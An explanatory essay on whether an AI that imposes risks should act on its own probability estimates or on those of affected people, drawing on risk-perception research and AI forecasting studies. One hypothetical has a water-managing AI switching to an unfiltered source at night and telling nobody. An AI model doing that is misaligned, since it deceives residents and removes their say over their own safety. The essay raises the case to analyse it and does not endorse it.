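# Whose risk estimates an AI should act on when its actions endanger people

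## What is the disagreement about?

Machines now make decisions that put people in some danger. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2022) gives the examples of a self-driving car, which cannot be certain how the objects around it will move, and a nursing robot, which may have to judge whether a symptom warrants an alarm. Each machine acts on an estimate of how likely someone is to get hurt. The people at risk often have their own estimates, which can differ widely from the machine's. The disagreement is about whether the machine should then act on its own estimate, on theirs, or on some combination.

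The question is older than AI. In *Risk*, Kristin Shrader-Frechette (1998) divided the ethics of hazardous technology into three questions: who should define a risk and how, who should evaluate it and by which rules, and when a society may impose it.

### Terms

*Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) defines imposing a risk on someone, roughly, as creating or increasing the chance that something bad will happen to them. By this definition, a driver who speeds past a school imposes a risk on the children even if he hits nobody. Philosophers call a risk that never leads to harm a pure risk. The affected people are those who would suffer the harm if it occurred, whether or not they use the machine or have heard of it.

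A risk estimate is a probability that a given action will lead to a given harm. One way to grade such estimates is by calibration, which compares them with how often the predicted events happen. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 200 days is well calibrated if it rains on about 20 of them, but has greatly underestimated the chance of rain if it rains on 60. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. In a place where it rains one day in ten, someone who says "10%" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella.

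Accuracy also does not guarantee calibration. In *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged how likely it was that images of white blood cells showed cancer. At the start, they sorted about 70% of the images correctly, but nearly half of their answers expressed at least 90% certainty one way or the other. The image classifier in the same experiment was underconfident. It was right 94% of the time, but its original probabilities implied a lower accuracy.

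Perceived risk is how dangerous the affected people think something is, which may include more than a probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), people's ratings of a danger depend largely on factors that traditional measures leave out, such as control and tampering with nature. Someone who calls a reservoir dangerous may mean that it is likely to kill, or partly that nobody asked them before building it. So a survey in which the public is more worried than the engineers doesn't show that the public has the probability wrong.

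A risk attitude is the weight someone gives to bad outcomes once everyone agrees on the probabilities. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) isolates it with choices like one between a routine that runs a computer at 115 teraflops (a measure of speed) for certain and another that runs it at either 200 or 30, with a 50% chance of each. Both options average 115 and the prompt states the odds, so choosing the certain option doesn't reflect doubt about the odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, which lies in a person's beliefs, from cautiousness, which lies in their choices. A pessimist and a cautious person may both refuse the same glass of water, the pessimist because they think it is probably bad and the cautious person because even a small chance that it is bad is too much. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses which risk attitude an AI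 should have, but the disagreement in the example below is over the probability itself.

### A town's water

An AI manages the water supply of a town of 10,000 people. It can pay for filtered water or switch to a cheap unfiltered source. It estimates that the unfiltered water would give each resident a 1 in 10 million chance of dying each year, which comes to one death in the town every thousand years. The residents believe the chance is 1 in 1,000, which comes to ten deaths every year. The example is adapted from *Regulation in Happyville* (Salanié and Treich, 2009), which describes an imaginary town whose citizens wrongly fear their drinking water.

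Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), set out guidelines on acceptable risk in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable, and 1 in 10,000 as the most that members of the public should bear when others impose a risk on them for society's benefit. The AI's estimate is a tenth of the lower limit, and the residents' estimate is ten times the upper one. Both sides could therefore fully accept HSE's guidelines and still reach opposite conclusions about whether the source's risk is acceptable.

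In the mirror case, the beliefs are reversed. The residents think the unfiltered water is safe and would like the savings, while the AI estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of death. The AI has five options, and distinguishing them requires both cases.

| The AI's option | Residents fear the water, AI thinks it safe | Residents think the water safe, AI fears it |
|---|---|---|
| Act on its own estimate | Unfiltered | Filtered |
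| Defer to the residents' estimate | Filtered | Unfiltered |
| Blend the two estimates | Depends on the formula | Depends on the formula |
| Inform the residents and ask | Whatever they then choose | Whatever they then choose |
| Take the safer option | Filtered | Filtered |

Deference means acting on another's estimate because it is theirs, without having come to share it. In the frightened town, caution and deference both lead to filtered water, so someone who looks only at that case could easily confuse them. They lead to different choices in the mirror case, where the AI is more worried than the town. Someone who wants filters in both towns wants the AI to act on whichever estimate is more alarming, which is not deference. Supporters of deference have to accept that the AI will sometimes open a source from which it expects ten deaths a year.

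The result of blending the two estimates depends almost entirely on the formula. The plain average of 1 in 10 million and 1 in 1,000 is about 1 in 2,000, five times HSE's limit for the public. If the AI's figure gets 90% of the weight, the average is still about 1 in 10,000, right at the limit, because even a tenth of the residents' figure is far larger than the AI's. Averaging the orders of magnitude instead (the geometric mean) gives 1 in 100,000, well inside the limit. Wanting a compromise is no reason to prefer one of these formulas over the others. The plain average also changes the AI's estimate far more when residents are frightened than when they are trusting. It raises the estimate five-thousandfold in the frightened town, but only halves it in the trusting town even if the residents put the chance at zero.

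The UK government's *Managing risks to the public*, a guide to appraising safety measures, recommends that officials find out what concerns people and why, and give them good information, alongside the technical analysis. Doing this may well resolve the disagreement. If the residents listen to the AI's explanation and still put the risk at 1 in 1,000, the AI has yet to decide whether it must act on their estimate.

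The safer option reduces only the risk from the water, and the money for the filters might have paid for a clinic. HSE makes a related point about electricity, which kills some people every year but saves many more by heating homes and running life-support machines.

### Evidence, cause and claim

People who say that the AI should listen to the residents can mean quite different things by it.

They may mean that the residents' belief is evidence about the water. Perhaps older residents remember a tannery upstream, or stomach trouble the last time the town used the source. The AI should then revise its estimate and act on the new one, which is not deference. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a reason to take lay doubts seriously: for people outside a field, the possibility that the experts are wrong can be a dominant part of the risk.

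The water figures support Hansson. Let *p* be the chance that the AI has missed a hazard that kills 1 in 1,000. This adds *p* × 1/1,000 to the estimate, so an AI whose overall estimate is 1 in 10 million must put *p* at 1 in 10,000 or less. That requires great confidence in its own tests. Suppose the confidence is justified, and that alarm among the residents is five times likelier if the hazard is real than if it is not. Then *p* rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 5 in 10,000, and the estimate rises to 1 in 2 million, which is still within what HSE considers acceptable. For the estimate to reach HSE's upper limit, alarm would have to be more than a thousand times likelier if the hazard is real. Treating residents' beliefs as evidence can therefore change a confident AI's estimate, but ordinary alarm will not change it much.

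A belief can also affect what people feel and do, whether or not it is true. In 1982 the US government evacuated Times Beach, Missouri, a town of 2,400, because it was contaminated with the chemical dioxin. Time's *The Danger in Doomsaying* quotes the town's last mayor, who described residents blaming dioxin for every common illness and neighbours quarrelling and even threatening to kill one another. Fear can have these effects even if nobody has received a harmful dose.

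Giving up the tap can also kill people. Suppose 2,000 people in the water town switch to private wells that carry a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000. The wells would then cause an average of 0.02 deaths a year, twenty times what the AI expects if the whole town drinks from the unfiltered source. Even an AI that counted only deaths and used only its own risk estimates might therefore pay for filters, if they kept people at the tap. The economic analysis in *Regulating an agent with different beliefs* bears on both towns. It finds that, in many situations, how far a regulator should change its policy depends on how far its beliefs are from the public's, not on whether the public overrates or underrates the risk.

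The last way a person's belief about a risk can matter is as a claim to decide whether the risk is taken. In 2018 some residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars being tested on their streets and threw rocks at them. Maheshwari and Nyholm report that one couple, whose ten-year-old son had a near miss with one of the cars, complained that nobody had asked them whether they wanted to be part of the test. Telling them the cars' accident rate would not address that complaint. The philosopher John Oberdiek, whose view Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss, holds that anyone who imposes a risk on people claims an authority over their lives that belongs to them. Hansson likewise wants to treat each exposed person as a "sovereign individual" with a right to fair treatment. But he recognises that this cannot give everyone a veto, because any resident could then forbid all the others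 to drive in the town or heat their houses with coal. A town with a single water supply would have to make decisions about it by a vote or something similar.

Small changes to the example show that these reasons are independent. If the AI switches to the unfiltered source at night and tells nobody, nobody is frightened, so belief as a cause no longer matters. The complaint that nobody asked is, if anything, stronger. If the AI instead investigates the tannery and every other reason the residents have, and finds nothing, their belief is no longer evidence about the water, but they are as afraid as before and still have had no say. If the town votes to leave such matters to the AI, the town has exercised its claim to decide, but many residents may still be afraid.

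So a person can consistently hold any one of the three views without the other two. An engineer might study the residents' complaints for evidence about the risk but give no weight to their fear or their votes. A mayor who thinks the fear is groundless and the residents are unfit to decide might filter the water only to prevent a panic. Someone else might grant that the residents know no toxicology and that their fear does no harm, but still insist that they should decide because it is their water.

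The choice between these views matters in practice, most plainly in the mirror case. There the residents' trust is at best weak evidence that the AI has overestimated the danger. They have no fear to relieve, and their trust makes them less safe because nobody will think to boil the water. Only the residents' claim to decide gives the AI much reason to open the cheap source.

### One estimate, many towns

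A water manager with a mistaken estimate endangers one town. If 5,000 towns of the same size use the same AI, its estimate affects 50 million people. The unfiltered source would then cause five deaths a year if the AI is right and 50,000 if the residents are. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) makes the general point that even if a harm is improbable in a single interaction, it becomes much more probable across all of a system's users over a year. A flaw in the AI's method would also affect every town, whereas 5,000 separate managers would at least make different mistakes. Thoma (2021) observes that the designers of such systems settle many risky choices at once, and that in many fields nobody could do this before, because drivers and doctors decided case by case.

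The people an AI's actions endanger are poorly placed to check its risk estimates. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) tested how people responded to a model's predictions in two domains, and found that calibrating the probabilities made no significant difference to how much they trusted the model. The participants had no real stake in the outcome, so this is weak evidence about a town choosing what to drink, but it suggests that people cannot recognize a well-calibrated AI by intuition.

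Counting deaths would not help much either. HSE puts the background risk of death at about 1 in 100 a year, which makes 100 deaths a year in a town of 10,000, give or take ten by chance. By Hansson's rule of thumb, epidemiological studies can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more. The residents' figure of ten extra deaths a year is at that threshold, and the AI's figure of one in a thousand years is far below it. If the town in the mirror case overruled the AI and the AI was right, ten people a year could die from the water for some time before anyone noticed.

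## How do expert and lay judgements of risk differ?

In the water example, the residents' estimate is ten thousand times the AI's. Few real gaps are that wide, but psychologists have found that ordinary people misjudge how common some causes of death are by a factor of a hundred or more. Perceived risk can include more than probability, so how an AI should interpret the residents' alarm depends on how much of it comes from their estimate of deaths.

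### Guessing death tolls

In the best-known experiments on how people judge death tolls, *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978), people in Oregon were asked about 41 causes of death. In one experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, judged which cause in each of 106 pairs killed more Americans, and how many times more. They could usually pick the bigger killer if it killed at least twice as many people, but their estimates of the ratio were off by an average factor of 22.5 for the median student and 17.6 for the median League member. Stroke killed 85% more people than all accidents, yet only about a fifth of each group chose it, and the students on average judged accidents to be 25 times as deadly as stroke.

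In another experiment the researchers told students that car accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the toll of each other cause. These are some of the average answers (geometric means, so that a few wild guesses don't dominate):

| Cause | Actual deaths a year | Students' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
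| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The students overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. They also gave higher estimates for dramatic causes than for quiet ones that killed similar numbers of people. They thought homicide killed about four times as many people as diabetes, when diabetes killed twice as many as homicide.

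Lichtenstein and colleagues attribute the second error to availability, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The local newspaper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide killed more people. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe a similar bias in two newspapers on opposite coasts. The newspapers' coverage correlated closely with people's estimates, but they warn that editors may print what readers already care about, so the correlation doesn't show that newspapers caused the errors.

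Telling people about the bias did not help. One group was given an explanation with worked examples and then tried to improve on earlier subjects' answers. They came closer to the truth 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for a group that got no explanation.

### Dread and the unknown

Those questions were all about deaths, but Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked about risk and left people freer to decide what that meant. Their 76 participants, also from the League of Women Voters, judged 30 activities and technologies, from vaccinations to handguns. They also scored each one on nine scales, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether skill can avert the harm, whether scientists understand the risk, and whether people feel a gut-level dread of it.

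The nine scores were correlated. Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that underlie many correlated scores, reduced them to two, which accounted for 80% of the variation. Psychologists now call these dimensions "unknown risk" (new, delayed, poorly understood) and "dread risk" (catastrophic, fatal, frightening). Nuclear power scored unusually high on both.

In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study online with 75 Americans. The participants ranked the 30 risks in nearly the same order as in 1978 (a correlation of 0.83), and the same two factors emerged. Dread now explained more of the variation and included how involuntary and uncontrollable a risk was. Nuclear power had dropped to tenth on the unknown factor.

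More dreaded risks were rated higher, but less known risks were rated *lower*, which doesn't fit the usual summary that people fear what is dreadful and unknown. Handguns and smoking, whose dangers are well known, were near the top of the list. In 1978, people wanted larger reductions in the risks they rated higher, but in the new study that correlation was weak and not significant. The replication's figures for acceptable risk are hard to believe in any case, since its participants apparently wanted skiing to be about ten times safer but handguns no safer. Both samples were also small, and the analysis used group averages, which can make the public's judgements look more consistent than those of its individual members.

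*Rating the Risks* compared how experts and three lay groups rated the same 30 items. For the 25 items with usable death statistics, the experts' ratings followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated "risk" and "deaths per year" as the same thing. The lay groups' ratings correlated only moderately with annual deaths. The experts' ratings had no relation to any of the nine scales.

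The experts rated nuclear power as less risky than the lay groups did, but X-rays, surgery and swimming as riskier. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The perception gap* (2012) describes the same split over radiation, where most experts worry less than the public about nuclear waste and more about medical X-rays and radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses.

### Are lay people wrong, or answering another question?

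The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks lay judgements of risk are mostly wrong. *The Laws of Fear* (Sunstein, 2001) begins with a project in which the US Environmental Protection Agency compared its experts' worries with the public's. The public put radioactive waste and hazardous waste sites among its top five health concerns and indoor radon near the bottom. Of these three, the experts ranked only radon high. The agency's spending seemed to follow the public's ranking. Sunstein argues that policy should generally follow the statistics instead.

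The evidence that best supports Sunstein comes from a survey by the psychologist Paul Slovic, who worked on all the early studies described above. Many lay people agreed that there is no safe level of exposure to a cancer-causing agent, and that someone exposed to one is likely to get cancer. Toxicologists overwhelmingly disagreed. These are claims about how chemicals work, so their truth doesn't depend on anyone's values.

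Sunstein overstates the pattern when he lists cancer and homicide among the causes of death that people overestimated. The students in the 1978 experiment estimated homicide deaths at less than half the actual number and cancer deaths at about a seventh. They overestimated these causes only relative to others with similar death tolls. A government that followed the statistics would therefore often worry more than its citizens about causes such as stroke.

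Slovic, however, holds that lay people have a "much richer" concept of risk than experts do, one that includes control, fairness, catastrophe and the interests of future generations. On this view, a League member can rank nuclear power as the greatest risk without believing that it kills the most people.

Sunstein replies that the experimenters supplied the scales. Someone who thinks pesticides kill thousands will also rate them as dreadful, so their dread may result from that estimate rather than being a separate concern. He also points to a survey of 90 hazards in which smoking ranked 9th and marijuana 85th. The two hardly differ in how voluntary or fair they are, and the obvious explanation is that people thought smoking killed far more of its users. He suggests testing this by comparing people's risk ratings with their own estimates of deaths.

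*Rating the Risks* found that four things together predicted the ratings of students and League members almost perfectly: dread, the chance that a mishap would be fatal, the deaths they expected in a normal year, and the deaths they expected in a disastrous year. So beliefs about deaths mattered, as Sunstein says, but dread and the chance of a fatal mishap also helped to predict the ratings, as Slovic would expect.

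Nuclear power shows how hard it is to tell whether lay people and experts disagree about probabilities or about values. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from it if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. A US government study put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about 2 million to 1 against it happening in the next year. At those odds, even an accident that killed 100,000 people would average out at one death every twenty years, far fewer than bicycles cause. The ratings are compatible with several explanations. The respondents may have thought a disaster was much more likely than the government did, which is a disagreement about probability. They may have thought 100,000 deaths at once were worse than 100,000 scattered ones, which is a value judgement. Or they may not have considered the odds at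 all. Sunstein (2002) argues in *Probability Neglect* that strong emotion makes people attend to how bad an outcome would be and not to how likely it is.

The political scientist Howard Margolis thinks that both camps have misread the ratings. In *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, he argues that a person's judgement depends on whether the danger and the drawbacks of avoiding it are each "on-screen", meaning that the person notices them. Someone who notices only the danger thinks "better safe than sorry", while someone who notices only the drawbacks thinks "waste not, want not". People weigh one against the other only when they notice both, and experience helps experts to notice what others miss. Margolis suspects that the scores for dread, control and so on are mostly justifications that people supply afterwards.

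His evidence is a set of cases in which public opinion reversed once people saw the drawbacks of reducing a risk. In one that Sunstein retells, New York parents demanded that the city remove asbestos from its schools, although experts thought the risk was small. The parents changed their minds when they learned that the work would close the schools for weeks, even though the asbestos was as dangerous as before.

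This shows that the demand for a precaution can depend on whether people have noticed its drawbacks. It doesn't show that the parents had overestimated the danger, because a parent who knew all along that the risk was tiny, but saw no reason to put up with it, would have behaved the same way. Some of Slovic's later experiments support Margolis better. In these, people rated a technology's risks as lower after being told about its benefits, which someone estimating only harm would have no reason to do. On the other hand, Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relation between average perceived risk and average perceived benefit across their 30 items, although this is a weak test because different people rated risk and benefit, and the instructions told them to keep the two apart.

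Sunstein is right that people have a poor knowledge of death tolls. Slovic is right that a risk rating is not simply an estimate of deaths, though he hasn't shown that the other factors in it are well considered. Margolis best explains why people drop a demand for safety without learning anything new about the danger.

### How much better are the experts?

In 2001 the psychologists Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the nine studies that had compared expert and lay judgements of risk. They found little evidence that experts judged risks differently from the public, or more accurately, though participants in this debate mostly assume that the experts have the facts right. The early studies had weak methods. In the later ones, the experts and lay people also differed in characteristics such as sex, which are related to risk ratings regardless of expertise.

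*Rating the Risks* surveyed 15 experts, including a lawyer, an economist and a geographer, but nobody is an expert on all the hazards they rated, which ranged from mountain climbing to food colouring. The experts' ratings matched the death statistics, but perhaps only because they took the question to be about deaths. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked lay people about deaths directly, but they didn't ask any experts. To show that experts are more accurate, a study has to ask both groups the same factual question.

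Experts can do badly when they have to go beyond their data. Slovic and colleagues report a test in which seven internationally known engineers predicted how high an embankment could rise before its clay foundation failed. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height, and all seven ranges missed it. If the engineers had been well calibrated and their errors independent, that would happen once in 128 such tests. In another study, researchers removed several major causes from a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. Mechanics with about 15 years' experience were almost as bad as lay people at noticing how much was missing. The government's estimate of reactor accidents had a similar weakness, and an official review concluded in 1978 that its margins of error were too narrow.

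Experts' views also vary with their field and employer. When Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith surveyed American scientists about nuclear power and its waste, life scientists saw more danger than physicists and engineers did. Toxicologists who worked for industry were far more optimistic about chemicals than those in government or universities. Sunstein acknowledges this bias, but points out that toxicologists' disagreements with one another were much smaller than their disagreement with the public. His reply is fair when the question is whether every dose of a carcinogen is dangerous, but less reassuring when it is whether a particular factory's waste is safe, especially if the factory is paying the experts.

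So the case for experts is strongest where someone has counted the deaths, because experts are more likely to know the count. An AI can have the count too, but that doesn't show how well it estimates risks where nobody has counted.

### Sheep in Cumbria

The sociologist Brian Wynne studied a case in which official experts had plenty of data, but from the wrong kind of place. In May 1986, rain washed radioactive caesium from the Chernobyl accident onto the hills of Cumbria, in north-west England. That June the British government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. Its scientists expected the contamination to fall to safe levels within about three weeks, but some farms remained under restrictions until 2012.

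The scientists had relied on what they knew of clay soils, which bind caesium so that plants can't absorb it. The Cumbrian uplands have acid, peaty soils, where caesium stays available to plants, so sheep kept eating contaminated grass.

The mistake about the soil came to light because the sheep stayed radioactive, not because the farmers discovered it. The farmers' expertise was in sheep. When scientists fenced some in on test plots to see whether spreading a clay mineral would reduce the contamination, the farmers warned that hill sheep do badly when penned. The scientists later gave up the experiment for that reason. Officials also suggested feeding the sheep straw, but the farmers said their sheep wouldn't eat it.

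The farmers also suspected Sellafield, a nearby nuclear site that had a serious reactor fire in 1957. Officials assured them that the caesium came from Chernobyl. Based on later measurements, scientists attributed only about half of it to Chernobyl, and the rest to older sources such as weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The farmers' suspicion came partly from distrust, but it also pointed to a likely source that officials had left out.

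Cumbrian farmers were well informed while the League members in Oregon were off by a factor of 17.6, probably because of what each group had been able to observe. The farmers had watched sheep all their lives, whereas most people have never come across a case of botulism. When Lichtenstein and colleagues asked students how often common English words appear in print, which people see by the thousands every day, the students' answers were much closer to the truth than the answers about deaths. An AI that manages a town's water should likewise take residents seriously about how the water tastes, when it turns brown and what used to stand upstream, but it has much less reason to trust their figure for annual deaths.

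### What a complaint is worth

Suppose the AI gives contamination a 1% chance, and complaints are three times as likely if the water is contaminated as if it is clean, say 30% rather than 10%. Out of 10,000 such towns, 100 would have contaminated water and 30 of those would complain, while 9,900 would have clean water and 990 of those would complain. So 30 of the 1,020 complaining towns, or about 3%, would have contaminated water. The AI should therefore raise its estimate to about 3% when a town complains, which may be enough to justify a laboratory test even if it isn't enough to justify filters.

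A lack of complaints is also evidence, though weaker. Of the 8,980 towns without complaints, 70 are contaminated, so the chance of contamination falls from 1% to about 0.8%.

More complaints can quickly raise the estimated chance of contamination, but only if people reach them independently. If three households complain independently, and each complaint is three times as likely when the water is contaminated, the odds rise by a factor of 27 and the chance of contamination reaches 21%. With five such households it is 71%. If one household complains and four neighbours repeat what they heard, the chance is only 3%. Sunstein describes how a whole community can become worried on the strength of one person's opinion, as each person reasonably trusts those who already believe there is a risk. The AI therefore needs to know how the residents came to be worried as well as how many are worried.

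How certain people sound is a poor guide to whether they are right. In a follow-up to the experiments on causes of death, people gave odds that they had picked the more common cause. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right 73% of the time, or odds of less than 3 to 1. When they gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. If residents are as overconfident about water, a resident's claim to be "a hundred to one" sure that it is contaminated provides roughly the threefold evidence in the example above.

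The most important question is whether people would have complained even if the water were safe. If a television programme about poisoned water alarms clean and contaminated towns equally, the AI should keep its estimate at 1%. But a metallic taste that began the day after the switch is much more likely if something is wrong. The same test applies to experts. If the water company's toxicologist would call the supply safe whatever the samples contained, that assurance shouldn't lower the AI's estimate.

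### Which parts are about probability?

A resident's belief that the water kills ten people a year is a risk estimate. It can be wrong, and the AI should treat it as evidence in the way just described. A complaint that science doesn't understand the hazard is also about probability, though less obviously, because it implies that the AI's own estimate may be unreliable.

Judgements about catastrophe involve both a question of fact and a question of value. The first is whether the water source could poison the whole town in one night. The second is whether losing 100 people in one night is worse than losing one a year for a century, and knowing more about the water won't answer it.

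Dread can also combine a belief about likelihood with a preference. Sunstein suspects that when people say they dread something, they may partly mean that they think it is likely. If so, the AI would count the same belief twice if it treated dread as a separate concern. But dread can also be about how people die. Sunstein cites evidence that people will pay more to prevent a death from cancer than a sudden one, and someone with perfectly accurate estimates could share that preference.

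Control and voluntariness also have a factual side. Sunstein suggests replacing them with the questions of whether people know about the risk and how much it would cost them to avoid it. The AI can find out whether residents know about the new source and what bottled water costs in the town. How much extra protection people deserve when they can't easily escape a risk is a question of value, and so is fairness. If the AI sent the unfiltered water only to the poorer half of the town, residents there could fully accept its risk estimate and still object that this was unfair.

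## Are an AI's risk estimates good enough to act on?

If an AI overrules the residents because of its own risk estimate, that estimate needs to be good. For everyday events, researchers can check this by asking an AI for forecasts and waiting to see what happens. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do very well on such tests.

### Forecasting everyday events

The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a given quarter. In spring 2026, both groups answered 99 questions, and the bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The combined forecast of the ten best bots scored 1.25 points per question below that of the professionals, a gap small enough to be chance. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025, and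 Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that it had shrunk to 0.26 points by summer 2026, though four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

ForecastBench, another benchmark, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' scores. But the superforecasters last took part in 2024. According to the institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, they and the latest models had answered no questions in common, so the comparison relies on adjusting scores for question difficulty.

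*Not So Fast*, a reply from Good Judgment, the company that organises the superforecasters, objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone on these questions, whereas they normally discuss and update their forecasts. It adds that when one model, GPT-4.5, was shown prediction-market prices, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

Metaculus compared the bots with current professionals, so the finding that bots nearly match expert forecasters doesn't depend on an old human baseline. The copying matters more for the water town, because nobody runs a betting market on its water and the AI would have no crowd forecast to copy.

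### Panels of simulated experts

A forecast can be scored once the event happens or fails to happen. Many risk estimates are never scored, such as the chance that a certain kind of attacker could break into a certain kind of hospital. Risk analysts often make these estimates with the Delphi method, in which experts separately give estimates and reasons, a mediator circulates an anonymous summary, and the experts revise their estimates.

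Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, replaced the experts with five copies of a language model, each told to play a different specialist, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. To test such panels' accuracy, they used known success rates of various AI agents on hacking tasks, a similar kind of quantity. They hid one rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the others in a single round.

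Panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 did well on all three sets of tasks. Their estimates correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98 and were off by about 5 percentage points on average. Guessing the mean of the other agents was off by 12 to 20 points. The panellists were worse at judging their own uncertainty, as the ranges they called plausible contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the tasks.

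An error of 5 percentage points hardly matters if the true rate is 40%, but it is half a million times as large as the water AI's estimate of 1 in 10 million.

### Agreeing with experts

Other studies compare models with human experts on questions that have no known answer. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how much AI would help criminals attack small businesses with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It put the same questions to five simulated experts, all played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The answers went into a formula that multiplies the number of criminals, the attacks each attempts, the chance of success and the damage.

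The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their figures for quantities, such as the number of criminals, were up to 70% lower. Such gaps grow when the figures are multiplied. If three quantities are each 70% too low, their product is less than 3% of what it should be. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

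The comparison can't show which group was right, but both gave some odd answers. One human expert's figure was a third of the baseline without AI, apparently because the expert ignored the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes expected less harm from a more capable AI, even though it could do everything the weaker one could.

Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study with other models. GPT-5.1's estimates stayed close to those of the human experts, while Claude Opus 4.1 estimated larger increases in the number of criminals and attacks than the experts did when the AI was very capable. So one model's estimates can look too low and another's too high when compared with the same experts. In a different study that Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, two panels of human experts disagreed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. GPT-5.1 was only 5 points from one panel, so it was necessarily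 far from the other.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment*, Pinto, Labaki and Miani (2026) asked 50 professionals and five models to assess a fictional supplier from its mostly reassuring answers to 18 questions about its security. On a scale from 0 to 10, the professionals rated the risk 3.60 on average, and the models rated it 1.94. The two groups largely agreed about which answers were most worrying (a correlation of 0.81). Pinto and colleagues conclude that the models underestimate risk.

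That conclusion goes too far, because a fictional supplier has no true level of risk to underestimate. A score of 3.6 isn't a probability either, and it may partly reflect a professional's habit of distrusting suppliers. Only 21 of the 50 participants worked in information security, and most of the others had other IT jobs. The models did agree more closely with senior than with junior staff, which suggests that their scores reflected some of what experienced people notice.

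Agreement with experts is good evidence of accuracy only if the experts are accurate, and the studies in the previous section gave little reason to assume they are. Models also learn from what experts have written, so they may have learned the experts' mistakes.

### Why good scores say little about rare events

ForecastBench uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how little skill at predicting rare events affects the score. Suppose a test has 50 questions about events with a 50% chance and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who gives those percentages scores about 0.149. One who still answers 50% on the first group but knows which of the rare events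 will happen scores 0.125.

At the probabilities in the water example, even huge errors barely change the score. If the true chance of death is 1 in 1,000 and the AI estimates 1 in 10 million, its expected score is only about 0.000001 worse than if it had given the true probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters, a gap 20,000 times as large. An AI could therefore have an excellent forecasting record and still be wrong by a factor of 10,000 about the chance of death in the water example.

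The town could instead count deaths. If each resident has a yearly chance *r* of dying from the water, the chance of seeing no such deaths in *N* resident-years is about e^(−*rN*), which falls to 5% when *rN* is about 3. To be 95% confident that the yearly risk is at most *r*, the town needs about 3/*r* resident-years without such a death.

| Ceiling on the yearly chance of death | Resident-years without a death | Time in a town of 10,000 |
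|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 (the residents' estimate) | 3,000 | Under 4 months |
| 1 in 10,000 (HSE's limit for the public) | 30,000 | 3 years |
| 1 in 1 million (broadly acceptable to HSE) | 3 million | 300 years |
| 1 in 10 million (the AI's estimate) | 30 million | 3,000 years |

So experience could refute the residents' estimate within months, but it would take 3,000 years to support the AI's. Both times assume that doctors can tell which deaths the water caused, which is hard when about 100 people in the town die each year from other causes.

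An AI that ran 5,000 such towns would collect 30 million resident-years of data in about seven months. But if the residents' risk estimate were right, 30,000 people would die in that time. And seven months without a death would not show whether a chemical causes cancer twenty years later.

An AI with good judgement about common events may not have good judgement about extreme ones. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) showed models the first 12 weeks of 1,339 historical measles outbreaks in US states and asked for a range of likely case numbers later in the season. More capable models gave better ranges two weeks ahead but worse ones twenty weeks ahead. For the longer forecasts, these models projected the early growth forward and put the top of the range far too high for most seasons.

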